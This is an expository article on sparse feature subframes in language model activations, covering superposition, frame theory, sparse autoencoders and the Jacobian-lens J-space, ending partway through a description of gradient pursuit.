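# Sparse feature subframes in language model activations, and when they can be identified

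## Activations, frames and subframes

A sparse feature subframe is a chosen subset of the directions that a language model uses to represent properties of its input, with only a few directions in the subset active on any one input. The phrase comes from interpretability research, which studies how trained neural networks produce their outputs. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) used it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to describe the J-space, a set of internal states that they built from directions linked to words a model could say. The underlying question is older and comes from signal processing. It asks whether someone who sees only a vector can identify the few components, drawn from a long list, that were added to produce it. This is sometimes possible, and it depends heavily on what exactly that person wants to identify.

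### The residual stream

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next token. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and then changes that vector at each of dozens of layers. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position.

Most of the activations discussed here are in the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and later work relies on their description. Each token position has a vector, and every layer takes a linear function of this vector as its input and adds its output back to the vector. At any depth, the vector is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

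The stream receives output from far more neurons than it has dimensions. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, and a single MLP layer (the part of each block that consists of individual neurons) typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have added their output to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1.

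The stream also has no privileged basis. If we rotate it and rotate every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model behaves exactly as before. Individual coordinates of an activation therefore have no particular meaning. If an activation has meaningful parts, we have to find the directions they lie along.

### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as whether the text is in French or whether the subject of the sentence is plural. It has a value on each input. Researchers have not agreed on a stricter definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three, is written with one of them in mind (features are whatever would get its own neuron in a sufficiently large model), and advises against committing to any of them too early.

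The working hypothesis is that each feature has a direction, and that an activation is a weighted sum of the directions of the features present. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, usefully split this into two assumptions. Take m features with directions f1, …, fm in a space of d dimensions. Linear representation means that an activation x is approximately

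α1 f1 + α2 f2 + … + αm fm

with non-negative weights α. Sparsity means that only k of those weights differ from zero on a typical input, with k much smaller than d. Linearity on its own is a weak claim. Once the directions span the space, every vector whatsoever is some weighted sum of them, if the weights may take either sign, so most of the content comes from sparsity. The features themselves can be complicated, nonlinear functions of the text; only the last step, from feature values to activation, is linear.

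These two claims are often made together with a third, that a later layer can read each feature's value off the activation with a single inner product. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) calls this linear accessibility and distinguishes it from linear representation. Even when an activation is an exact sum of feature directions, reading it this way can give wrong values.

A model can store more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular, which is called superposition. At most d directions in a d-dimensional space can be mutually perpendicular, but far more can be nearly so. If pairs of unit vectors may have inner products of up to ε in absolute value, the number that fit grows exponentially with the dimension, at a rate proportional to ε² (Levine, 2026, *Math for AI Safety*). When two directions overlap, the features interfere,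 meaning that activity in one shifts the reading of the other. Sparsity limits this interference because features that are rarely active are rarely active together. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer et al., 2026) gives the example of marine biology and abstract algebra, which almost never turn up in the same text and so can share dimensions with little interference.

The evidence that networks do this comes from deliberately small ones. Elhage and colleagues made synthetic inputs x in which each feature was zero with some fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1. They trained a network to compress x into fewer dimensions, as h = Wx, and then reconstruct it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With five features, two dimensions and inputs in which most features were active, the network kept the two most important features in perpendicular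 directions and dropped the other three. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them, in directions that were no longer all perpendicular. It first placed features in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and later in other regular shapes. A purely linear network never stored extra features this way. The ReLU and a negative bias b let the network remove small amounts of interference. Elhage and colleagues call it very unclear how far these results carry over to real networks, so superposition in language models remains a hypothesis, though a well-motivated one. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* shows theoretically that a layer can hold exponentially many features relative to its neurons, even when the features must also be linearly accessible.

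### Frames and bases

Directions that outnumber the dimensions cannot form a basis. What they can form is a frame. In the standard definition, which Casazza, Heinecke and colleagues (2010), in *Optimally Sparse Frames*, set out, vectors φ1, …, φN are a frame if there are constants A and B, with 0 < A ≤ B < ∞, such that for every vector x

A‖x‖² ≤ |⟨x, φ1⟩|² + … + |⟨x, φN⟩|² ≤ B‖x‖².

Here ⟨x, φ⟩ is the inner product of x and φ, and ‖x‖ is the length of x. The middle expression sums the squared inner products of x with all the frame vectors. The left-hand inequality guarantees that every non-zero x has a non-zero inner product with at least one frame vector, and the right-hand inequality limits the sum to a fixed multiple of ‖x‖².

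In finite dimensions, a finite set of vectors is a frame exactly when it spans the space, as *Metric, Schauder and Operator-Valued Frames* (2022) states in a theorem. This is much easier to check than the definition. If the vectors do not span the space, some non-zero x is perpendicular to all of them, so the middle sum is zero for that x and no positive A works. If they do span it, the sum is positive for every x of length 1, and since it varies continuously over the unit sphere, it has a smallest value there, which serves as A. A suitable B always exists for a finite set.

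The constants A and B still show how evenly the vectors cover the space. If the frame vectors are the columns of a matrix W, the best A and B are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of W times its transpose (*Sparse Signal Processing with Frame Theory*, 2012). The frame is tight when the two are equal. For example, five unit vectors in the plane, spaced 72 degrees apart, form a tight frame. By a formula in *Frames for subspaces of ℂᴺ* (2014), both of its constants equal the number of vectors divided by the number of dimensions, 5/2. Ivanov and colleagues use the same matrix to study superposition, and prove that the features in the toy networks form tight frames once the available dimensions are full.

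A basis is a frame that no longer spans the space if any of its vectors is removed. *The Art of Frame Theory* calls a frame overcomplete if at least one of its vectors can be removed and the rest still form a frame. This difference matters for identification because a vector has exactly one set of weights in a basis but infinitely many in an overcomplete frame, so choosing a single set requires a further rule.

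The term "sparse frame" also has an unrelated, older meaning. Casazza and colleagues use it for a frame whose vectors have few non-zero entries, which makes inner products faster to compute. One of their examples has ten vectors in four dimensions, and only 14 of the 40 entries in its matrix are non-zero. In the literature on language models, the feature directions can be dense, and "sparse" means that each activation uses few of them. The older meaning would be of little use there because it depends on the choice of coordinates, and the residual stream has no preferred coordinates.

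### Subspace, subframe, active set, cones

A subframe is a fixed subset of a frame's vectors, chosen by some criterion such as a link to vocabulary tokens. Three similar objects can be confused with it. The table uses the five plane vectors from above, numbered f1 to f5 anticlockwise, with f1, f2 and f3 as the subframe.

| Object | What it contains | Same on every input? | In the pentagon |
|---|---|---|---|
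| Linear subspace | All weighted sums of the chosen directions, with weights of either sign | Yes | The whole plane |
| Subframe | The chosen directions themselves | Yes | f1, f2, f3 |
| Active set | The directions with non-zero weight on one input | No | f1 and f2 on one input, f3 alone on another |
| Union of cones | All non-negative sums of at most k of the chosen directions | Yes | Three rays if k = 1, a 144-degree wedge if k = 2 |

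Any k directions, added with non-negative weights, fill a cone, and the union of cones collects the cones for every choice of k directions. This union is not a subspace because, with k = 1, it contains f1 and f2 but not their sum.

This matters in practice because a subframe can span the whole stream. The token-linked directions of Gurnee and colleagues outnumber the stream's dimensions and typically span all of it, so projecting an activation away from their linear span would delete the activation. The J-space is a small part of the space of possible activations only because they limit k, usually to 25 or lower.

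Their paper uses the prefix "sub" in two ways. In the main text, it means that the token-linked directions are a subset of a larger frame made up of all the model's feature directions. In the formal appendix, it means that the sparse combinations don't fill the whole space. The appendix's sense applies to any finite list of directions once k is below the dimension. The main text's sense is a claim that could be false, because it requires that the larger frame exists and contains the token-linked directions. From here on, "sub" means a subset. The appendix is also inconsistent about signs. Its prose describes non-negative cones, but its formula projects onto linear spans, which allow negative weights. This difference changes the answer in the example that follows.

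### One activation, three explanations

Let f1 point along the horizontal axis. To three decimals the five directions are

f1 = (1, 0)
f2 = (0.309, 0.951)
f3 = (−0.809, 0.588)
f4 = (−0.809, −0.588)
f5 = (0.309, −0.951)

Suppose that features 1 and 2 are active, each with weight 1. The activation is y = f1 + f2 = (1.309, 0.951).

Now f2 lies midway between f1 and f3, and f1 + f3 = (0.191, 0.588), which is 0.618 times f2. Turned round, f2 = 1.618 f1 + 1.618 f3. Substituting this into y gives

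y = 2.618 f1 + 1.618 f3,

and the coordinates confirm it: 2.618 − 1.309 = 1.309, and 1.618 × 0.588 = 0.951. By symmetry f1 lies midway between f5 and f2, so that

y = 1.618 f5 + 2.618 f2,

with coordinates 0.500 + 0.809 = 1.309 and −1.539 + 2.490 = 0.951. Three different pairs of features produce the same activation exactly. No other pair does so with non-negative weights, since the two directions would have to lie on either side of y and less than half a turn apart.

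All three explanations have k = 2, so a preference for fewer features cannot separate them. The sum of the weights distinguishes the true pair, for which it is 2, from the other two, for which it is 4.236. Sparse autoencoders, the small networks that researchers train to find feature directions, commonly include a penalty on this sum, and recovery theorems give conditions under which minimising it returns the true features. But minimising the sum is an additional rule, and other reasonable rules give different answers. The standard reconstruction formula of frame theory picks the weights with the smallest sum of squares. For y these are 0.524, 0.524, −0.200, −0.647 and −0.200, so all five features are active. If weights may be negative, y is also −1.618 f4, which uses fewer features than the true answer and has a smaller sum of absolute weights, 1.618. Only the assumption that weights are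 never negative rules it out.

Taking inner products with the feature directions does not settle which features are active. Levine, who uses this same pentagon, notes that projecting y onto f1 gives 1.31 instead of the true value of 1 because of interference from f2. The five readings are 1.309, 1.309, −0.5, −1.618 and −0.5. Discarding the negative readings, as a ReLU would, leaves features 1 and 2, the correct active set, with values about 31 per cent too high. If the network had instead added 2.618 f1 and 1.618 f3, the vector and all five readings would have been the same, so the reading for feature 3 would have been −0.5 even though it was strongly active.

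Such ambiguity is easy to produce in the plane, because two active features already span both dimensions. Exact ties are much harder to produce with 25 active features in a space of several thousand dimensions, and whether they occur depends on how the feature directions overlap. At either scale, sparsity narrows the candidates, but choosing among them also requires a sign constraint, a penalty, a bound on the overlaps, or evidence from many activations.

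### Four claims about identification

The statement that somebody has "identified the subframe" can stand for any of four claims, and they need different evidence.

Identifying a subframe may mean recovering the active set of a single activation when the frame is already known. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, studies this problem. In the pentagon example, recovery fails without further assumptions, even though every direction is known exactly.

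It may mean that one can recover the frame from data. A trained network does not come with a list of its feature directions, so a researcher has to infer the directions and weights together from a large collection of activations. Levine points out that classical results determine the frame, up to relabelling and rescaling, when the weights are exactly sparse and the active sets are well spread, but that real activations violate these conditions because features co-occur. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) offers a different guarantee. If the inputs cover each combination of features, then any other dictionary that is efficient in both size and description length must either match the original or use at least twice as many features on some input. This condition is demanding, since many combinations may never appear in text.

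A subset of directions has a distinct role if it does something that comparable subsets do not. Testing for such a role requires a comparison with other directions of similar size and strength, but it does not require the whole frame. Gurnee and colleagues can test for a distinct role directly because they compute their token-linked directions from the model's derivatives, averaged over a thousand prompts, without first learning a feature frame. Their method does not establish that these directions belong to the model's feature frame, which is a claim about the frame itself.

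Finally, it may mean that the chosen subset carries a behaviour: the behaviour fails when the subset's contribution is removed from the activation, or survives when little else is kept. Testing this requires an intervention, such as overwriting one component of the activation with its value from a different input, because a direction can predict what a model will do without helping to produce it. Even a clean result does not settle the subset's role, because a large enough random subset of directions might carry the same behaviour just as well.

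## The view that activations are sparse sums of single directions

The simplest account of the larger frame combines linear representation with sparsity and gives every feature its own direction. Elhage and colleagues argue that network architecture makes this likely. Most of a network's computation is linear. A neuron that compares its input with a template gives a larger output when the match is better, so it naturally writes an amount along a direction. A neuron in the next layer can read that amount in one step, whereas a nonlinear code would take more than one layer to read. They also suspect that features are more than a convenient choice of coordinates. For example, "cat plus car" seems to be a mixture of two features rather than a feature itself. If so, there is a correct list of directions to find.

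### From photographs to word senses

The method for finding it comes from vision research. Deng and colleagues trace the method to two papers that Bruno Olshausen and David Field published in 1996 and 1997. Olshausen and Field looked for a dictionary of image elements that could represent each small patch of a natural photograph as a sum of only a few elements. Although their procedure had no built-in information about edges, the elements it produced resembled the receptive fields of simple cells, which are neurons in the visual cortex that respond to edges at a particular place and angle.

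The same procedure works on any collection of vectors. Put n activations side by side as the columns of a matrix X, and look for a dictionary Φ and non-negative weights α that make

(1/n) (‖X − Φα‖² + λ‖α‖₁)

as small as possible. The first term is the reconstruction error, the second is the sum of the weights, and λ sets how much error a sparser answer is worth. This procedure is called sparse coding.

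Deng and colleagues credit Manaal Faruqui and colleagues (2015) and Sanjeev Arora and colleagues (2018) with applying sparse coding to text. Arora's group argued that the vector for a word with several senses is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for those senses, and that sparse coding can separate them. Deng and colleagues give an example from the token vectors of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The three largest components of the vector for "season" correspond to television and radio shows, the seasons of the year, and lengths of time. The nearest neighbours of the whole vector mix these senses, and include "playoff", "episode" and "winter".

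### What the toy networks learn

Real text comes without an answer key, so a plausible decomposition could still be wrong. This is the gap that the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues fill. The loss that they minimise, when they rebuild the feature values x as x′, is the sum over inputs and features of

I_i (x_i − x′_i)²,

where I_i is the importance the experimenters assign to feature i. They vary sparsity by changing the probability S that a feature is zero. With five features in two dimensions, S = 80 per cent gives two pairs of opposite directions and leaves the least important feature out. At 90 per cent the network stores all five, as a pentagon.

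The case of two equally important features in one dimension shows why. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active. The network can keep the first feature and always output the average value of the second. Its expected loss is then the variance of the second feature, p/3 − p²/4. Alternatively, it can give the features opposite directions, so that the compressed value is h = x1 − x2. When only one feature is active, the sign of h shows which, the ReLU sets the other output to zero, and both outputs are exact. When both are active, they partly cancel, and each output is wrong by the smaller of the two values, for an expected loss of p²/3. Sharing the dimension gives a lower loss when p is below 4/7. At p = 0.1, the loss is 0.0033, compared with 0.0308 for dropping a feature. Elhage and colleagues trained ten networks at each of many settings of importance and sparsity, and found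 an abrupt switch of this kind.

The ReLU is essential. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that when two features share one dimension, every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. With a ReLU, the unexplained share shrinks towards zero as the features become sparser. In the calculation above, it is about 5 per cent at p = 0.1.

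In larger networks, inputs with one active feature come to dominate the loss as sparsity rises. For those inputs the ReLU removes negative interference at no cost, which explains why opposite pairs appear first. Elhage and colleagues then gave 400 equally important features 30 dimensions, and measured how much of a dimension each feature had to itself:

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²,

where W_i is the direction of feature i and Ŵ_i is the same direction scaled to length 1. In the pentagon the sum in the denominator is 5/2, the frame constant from the previous section, so each feature has 2/5 of a dimension. The measured values clustered at a few fractions, including 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/4 for tetrahedra. Elhage and colleagues think that some of this neatness is probably peculiar to the toy setting.

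The experiments show that training can produce exactly the structure the view describes. The conditions were favourable, because the experimenters chose the features, made them independent in the main runs and rewarded the network for returning each one separately. Language models are instead trained to predict the next token, and this objective can favour a neuron that mixes features even when nothing is in superposition. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) imagine a single neuron that is either on or off and four features that never occur together, each of which predicts a different token. If the neuron responds only to the first feature, the average prediction loss is (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82. If it responds to the first two, the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69.

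This example helped persuade them to stop trying to design models whose neurons each have one meaning, and to decompose ordinary models after training instead.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Sparse coding solves a new optimisation problem for every activation. A sparse autoencoder instead uses a small network to compute the weights in one pass. Bricken and colleagues preferred the autoencoder because it can handle billions of activations and is about as powerful as a layer of the model itself. A more powerful method might find features that the model cannot access.

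An autoencoder with n latents receives an activation x. Its encoder gives every latent a value,

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc),

by taking one inner product per latent, adding a bias and setting negative results to zero. Its decoder then adds up the latents' directions, which are the columns of W_dec:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre.

Training adjusts all of these numbers to reduce

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z1 + … + zn).

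The second term, the L1 penalty, makes most latents zero. Halving every z and doubling every decoder direction would halve an unweighted L1 penalty without changing x̂, so *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) multiplies each z in the penalty by the length of its decoder direction. The penalty also makes the weights too small. If the true weight on a single unit direction is a, then (a − z)² + λz is smallest at z = a − λ/2, so every active latent is too small by λ/2.

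Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, drop the sparsity penalty and train on reconstruction error alone. Their TopK encoder keeps the k largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero. This fixes the number of active latents directly, but simple and complicated tokens get the same number. A third option, JumpReLU, leaves values above a threshold unchanged and sets the rest to zero. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) describes a TopK autoencoder with k = 64 for the residual stream of OpenAI's GPT-4o. After training, a JumpReLU replaced TopK so that any one latent could be computed without the others. Its shared threshold kept 64 latents active on average.

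To see what these choices do in the pentagon, suppose training has found the five true directions and the encoder uses them too. For f1 + f2, an encoder bias of −0.309 lowers the two readings of 1.309 to the correct value of 1. The activation f1 alone gives readings of 1 for latent 1, 0.309 for latents 2 and 5, and −0.809 for the other two. The same bias removes the false readings for latents 2 and 5 but also lowers latent 1 to 0.691, about 31 per cent too low. TopK with k = 2 also keeps latent 2 or latent 5, although neither feature is present.

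Large autoencoders also waste capacity on dead latents, which no longer activate on any input and so receive no further training signal. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 per cent of latents died when they did nothing to prevent it. To reduce this, they start the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and add a second loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error.

### How researchers score a dictionary

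Three numbers appear in almost every report. The first is the average number of active latents per token, known as L0. The second is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction explains. For the third, researchers run the language model, replace the activation with its reconstruction partway through, and see how much worse the predictions become. They usually express the result as loss recovered,

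(loss with activation deleted − loss with reconstruction) / (loss with activation deleted − original loss).

This ratio makes residual-stream autoencoders look better than they are. Deleting the whole stream raises the loss so much that the denominator is very large, and even a poor reconstruction scores well. If the original loss were 2 and deletion raised it to 12, a score of 98 per cent would still mean a loss of 2.2. Gao and colleagues' largest autoencoder for GPT-4 scores 98.2 per cent on this measure. By the measure they prefer, GPT-4 with the autoencoder spliced in predicts text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

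None of these scores directly measures whether an autoencoder has found the right directions. Gao and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with unlimited latents and k = 1 could reconstruct every activation perfectly by placing a latent at every point in the space, but those latents would be uninformative.

### From 512 neurons to millions of latents

The results that made the method standard came from Anthropic in 2023 and from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024.

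| | Bricken and colleagues | Templeton and colleagues | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | One-layer transformer | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 |
| Activations | 512 MLP neurons | Residual stream, middle layer | Residual stream, five-sixths of the way through |
| Latents | 512 to 131,072 | About 1, 4 and 34 million | Up to 16 million |
| Sparsifier | L1 penalty | L1 penalty | TopK |
| Dead latents | 168 of 4,096 in the main run | 2%, 35% and 65% | 7% in the largest |
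| Fit | 79% of loss recovered with 4,096 latents, 94.5% with 131,072 | At least 65% of variance explained | Loss equal to 10% of GPT-4's training compute |

Bricken and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on 8 billion activations. One of its latents responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens that activate the latent. Among tokens that activate it above about 5, the share is 98 per cent. No single neuron responds this specifically to Arabic script, and the most similar one responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Subtracting the latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters, and fixing the latent at a high value made the model produce them.

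They chose that latent because it was easy to check, so they also scored a broader sample. One of the authors rated latents and neurons without knowing which were which, looking at weak activations as well as strong ones. The median neuron scored 0, which meant he could not form a hypothesis about it. The median latent scored 12, and the authors considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The sample was small, with 162 latents and neurons in total, and the scorer had a stake in the method. Latents also did better in an automated check, in which Anthropic's model Claude used a description of each latent or neuron to judge which tokens it would make more likely. Claude was right 74 per cent of the time for latents and 58 per cent for neurons, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

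Work on Claude 3 Sonnet largely resolved a concern raised in 2023 that these results might hold only for tiny models. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, or about one in 100,000 of the largest dictionary. Templeton and colleagues found latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, sarcasm and errors in code. Many latents responded to the same concept in several languages, and some responded to relevant images even though the autoencoder was trained only on text. Loss fell roughly as a power law in training compute. As compute increased, the optimal number of latents grew somewhat faster than the optimal number of training steps.

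Gao and colleagues tested whether their autoencoders had found features one would expect in a good dictionary. For each of 61 classification tasks, such as detecting sentiment or identifying a language, they looked for the single latent that best predicted the label. On GPT-4, the scores improved as the autoencoder trained, even though it never saw the labels, and they were better than the scores from individual coordinates of the residual stream.

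Their scaling law is less encouraging. For GPT-4, they fitted the unexplained share of variance with n latents, k of them active, as

exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k).

The second term does not depend on n. It is about 0.20 at k = 32 and 0.18 at k = 128, so under this fit roughly a fifth of the variance would remain unexplained no matter how many latents were added. Gao and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain noise or some other kind of structure, and researchers still dispute which.

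### Larger collections since 2024

Since then, public releases have grown mainly in coverage. Google DeepMind (2024) published Gemma Scope, a set of hundreds of autoencoders for two open models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. In December 2025, it released Gemma Scope 2, which covers every size of its Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters (Google DeepMind, 2025). Producing it required storing about 110 petabytes of data, and the company believed it was the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab at the time.

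According to the *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*, Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer and its sublayers, and includes a set of models that span several layers. It also contains transcoders, which reproduce what a sublayer computes instead of reconstructing its activations. A newer training scheme called Matryoshka helps the autoencoders detect more useful concepts, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page. This scheme trains nested portions of the dictionary to each reconstruct the activation on their own.

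The 2024 results are still the ones usually cited for dictionary size. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) cites Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 when it says that the method scales to leading models. Size is no longer the obstacle it seemed in 2023, but completeness is still a problem, because Templeton and colleagues call their own set of latents incomplete and say that they lack a rigorous way to check whether it captures the model's computation.

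### Testing sparsity directly

A trained sparse autoencoder has few active latents because its loss penalizes them or its encoder limits their number, so a low L0 is poor evidence that the activations were sparse to begin with. Deng and colleagues tried to measure sparsity with a method that could also show that the activations were not sparse.

Counting non-zero weights overestimated the true number of features, so a normalised loss replaced the count. This is the final sparse coding loss divided by the product of λ and the average size of the largest weight. If a dictionary reconstructs each activation exactly from k features of equal weight c, the loss is λkc and the normalised loss is k. Reconstruction errors raise the normalised loss, so a decomposition cannot get a low value by ignoring part of the activation.

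They tested the measure on synthetic data with 256 dimensions and 1,024 random feature directions. The normalised loss was close to the true number of active features (weighted by how active they were) up to about 20, then levelled off. It also separated sparse sums from three kinds of data without this structure: a Gaussian cloud, a heavy-tailed cloud, and vectors whose coordinates were all randomly plus or minus one. The separation may weaken when features greatly outnumber dimensions, as they do in language models according to this view, because sparse sums then start to look Gaussian.

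On the token vectors of three families of language models, the normalised loss was far below the Gaussian value. It rose with the number of dimensions, but more slowly. To test later layers, Deng and colleagues ran four small versions of BERT, an older Google language model, on sentences from Wikipedia abstracts. All layers counted as sparse. Sparsity was highest in the input layer, fell with depth, and rose again in the last layers. They suggest that the middle layers hold many higher-level features, and that the final layers keep only those that matter for the prediction.

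This gives the view modest support. The Gaussian used for comparison has no correlations between its coordinates, while activations have many. A Gaussian with the same correlations as the activations would have been a harder test. The models are also very small by current standards.

Bereska and colleagues measure how many features a layer uses over a whole dataset. They take each latent's share p_i of the total activation, compute the entropy H = −Σ p_i ln p_i, and report e^H, which equals 5 when five latents have equal shares. In toy networks, the measure correlated with the known number of features at r = 0.94. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, the count peaked in the early MLP layers and then declined. This is compatible with Deng and colleagues' layer pattern, because a layer can use many features over a dataset but only a few on each token.

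### What the view predicts

If latents match directions that the model uses, altering one should change the output in the way suggested by the text that activates it. An autoencoder is trained without information about what later layers do with an activation, so its training doesn't guarantee this. The prediction held for the Arabic latent and for latents for Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of writing binary data as text). If latents merely summarised the statistics of text, there would be no reason to expect such effects. But these cases were hand-picked, and Shi and colleagues warn that a network need not use a feature just because someone can describe it well. They also cite a 2026 result in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests.

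In the toy networks, superposition appears only when features are sparse, so the view also predicts that a network whose inputs use most features at once should have no more features than neurons. Bereska and colleagues counted no more features than neurons in small networks trained on algorithmic tasks. They think the likely reason is that the inputs lacked sparsity. This result is hard to explain if the extra features always come from the autoencoder, because their autoencoders had spare latents.

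If features belong to language more than to a particular network, separately trained models should share them. Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer from a different random initialization and looked for counterparts of their four chosen latents. The correlation between a latent's activations and its counterpart's was 0.85 for base64 and 0.91 or 0.92 for the other three. Whole dictionaries match less closely than these four latents do, even when the dictionaries are trained on the same model.

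The claim that each feature has a single direction is more open to challenge than the claim of sparsity. It implies that moving along a direction only strengthens or weakens one property, which would be false of a feature whose values lie on a circle or a plane. It also implies that the number of directions is finite, so latents should stop splitting once a dictionary is large enough. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64 in a dictionary of 512, three in a dictionary of 4,096 and many more at 16,384. They conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would converge on a fixed, ideal set of features, but the splitting they observed had not stopped.

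## The view that token-linked features form a distinct subframe

The sparse-sum view treats all feature directions alike. Gurnee and colleagues claim that a minority of directions, those linked to words the model could produce, have a role that the rest lack. In their account, a model relies on these directions to report what it is processing, maintain a concept on request, or carry an intermediate result from one reasoning step to the next. The remaining directions make up most of the activation and handle routine work such as grammar.

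Most of the experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its layers renumbered from 0 to 100 so that a layer's number is its depth as a percentage. Gurnee and colleagues also compare the subset with the "global workspace" in a theory of conscious access in the brain. Dehaene and Naccache, two of the theory's developers, examine this comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026).

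### From derivatives to token vectors

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, measures how a small change in an activation affects the tokens that the model produces now or later. Suppose we add a small vector δ to the activation h_ℓ,t at layer ℓ and position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final activation at that position and, through attention, at every later position t′. For a small δ the shift is approximately linear:

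shift in h_final,t′ ≈ (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t) δ.

The matrix of derivatives in brackets is the Jacobian. It has as many rows and columns as the residual stream has dimensions.

A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes two things, the model's general tendency to mention a concept and the particular use of that concept in the prompt. To isolate the first, Gurnee and colleagues average over source positions t, over all positions t′ from t onwards, and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text like the model's training data:

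J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t].

The last step brings in the vocabulary. The unembedding matrix W_U has one row w_q for each token q, and the score of q is the inner product of w_q with the final activation. If we leave out the normalisation that comes just before this step, adding δ changes the average score of q by

w_q · (J_ℓ δ) = (J_ℓᵀ w_q) · δ.

The vector j_q = J_ℓᵀ w_q is the J-lens vector of token q at layer ℓ. A change along j_q raises the average score of q more than any other change of the same length. Stacking these vectors as rows gives the matrix W_U J_ℓ.

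One backward pass per dimension of the stream yields the matrices for all layers. The published pseudocode sums over later positions instead of averaging, and *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) uses the same definition. If prompts have equal length and all pairs of positions count equally, summing only multiplies the matrix by a constant. For Sonnet 4.5, the derivatives stop one layer before the end, because including the last layer sometimes made the results noisier.

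To read an activation h, Gurnee and colleagues multiply it by J_ℓ, apply the model's own normalisation and unembedding, and sort the tokens by score. Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix gives an older method, the logit lens, which assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates as the final layer. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on Hugging Face, compares the two on a small Gemma model with 34 layers and the text "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The J-lens ranks "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24, while "spider" and "legs" appear with the logit lens only after layer 26.

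Gurnee and colleagues ran a larger comparison on six sets of prompts. Each prompt requires a known intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens ranked these concepts higher than the logit lens did on all six sets. It also ranked them higher than did the tuned lens, which trains a linear map at each layer to match the model's final output. The J-lens beat both even when averaged over just ten prompts. It was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, which makes sense because it is meant to find concepts the model is not about to output.

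*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) gives a useful way to see what the vectors contain. Any matrix has a singular value decomposition, here J_ℓ = UΣVᵀ, and substituting it into the definition gives

j_q = Σ_i σ_i (u_i · w_q) v_i.

Each v_i is a direction at layer ℓ, and σ_i is the factor by which the averaged later layers stretch a change along it. Every J-lens vector is therefore a mixture of the v_i, weighted towards directions that later layers amplify. The J-space differs from the span of the most amplified directions because it also depends on the vocabulary and on a limit on how many vectors can be combined.

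### Why the J-space needs a sparsity limit

The J-lens vectors typically span the whole residual stream, so every activation is a weighted sum of them. Gurnee and colleagues therefore restrict the J-space to non-negative sums of only k J-lens vectors, which form a union of cones.

The definition leaves k open, and Gurnee and colleagues call the choice somewhat arbitrary. By Carathéodory's theorem, the J-space contains every non-negative combination of J-lens vectors once k reaches the number of dimensions. Below that point, increasing k always enlarges the J-space and improves the fit, so the fit alone cannot determine the right value.

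For a chosen k, call the union of cones F. The distance from an activation x to the J-space is

d_F(x) = min ‖x − y‖ over all y in F.

The nearest point y is the J-space component of x, and x − y is the remainder. The formal appendix also defines a distance between two candidate spaces F and G, for example J-spaces built from different Jacobians or different vocabularies:

Δ(F, G) = √E[(d_F(x) − d_G(x))²],

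where the average runs over activations that the model actually produces. A one-sided version counts only activations that G fits worse than F does, and so measures how far F is from being contained in G.

A small Δ is weak evidence that two candidates contain the same concepts. Two rays at 30 degrees on either side of an activation are equally far from it, so Δ would be zero for two quite different sets. Δ would also separate the J-space poorly from an arbitrary frame. If the J-space component holds 10 per cent of an activation's squared length and the component in some random frame holds almost none, the two distances are about 0.95 and 1 times the activation's length.

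### Gradient pursuit, step by step

Finding the nearest point exactly would require trying every set of k vectors, and with 100,000 tokens and k = 25 there are about 10¹⁰⁰ sets. Gurnee and colleagues instead use gradient pursuit, which builds up one set greedily. Its usual form, with the weights kept non-negative, works as follows.

1. Start with no vectors, and set the residual r equal to the activation x.
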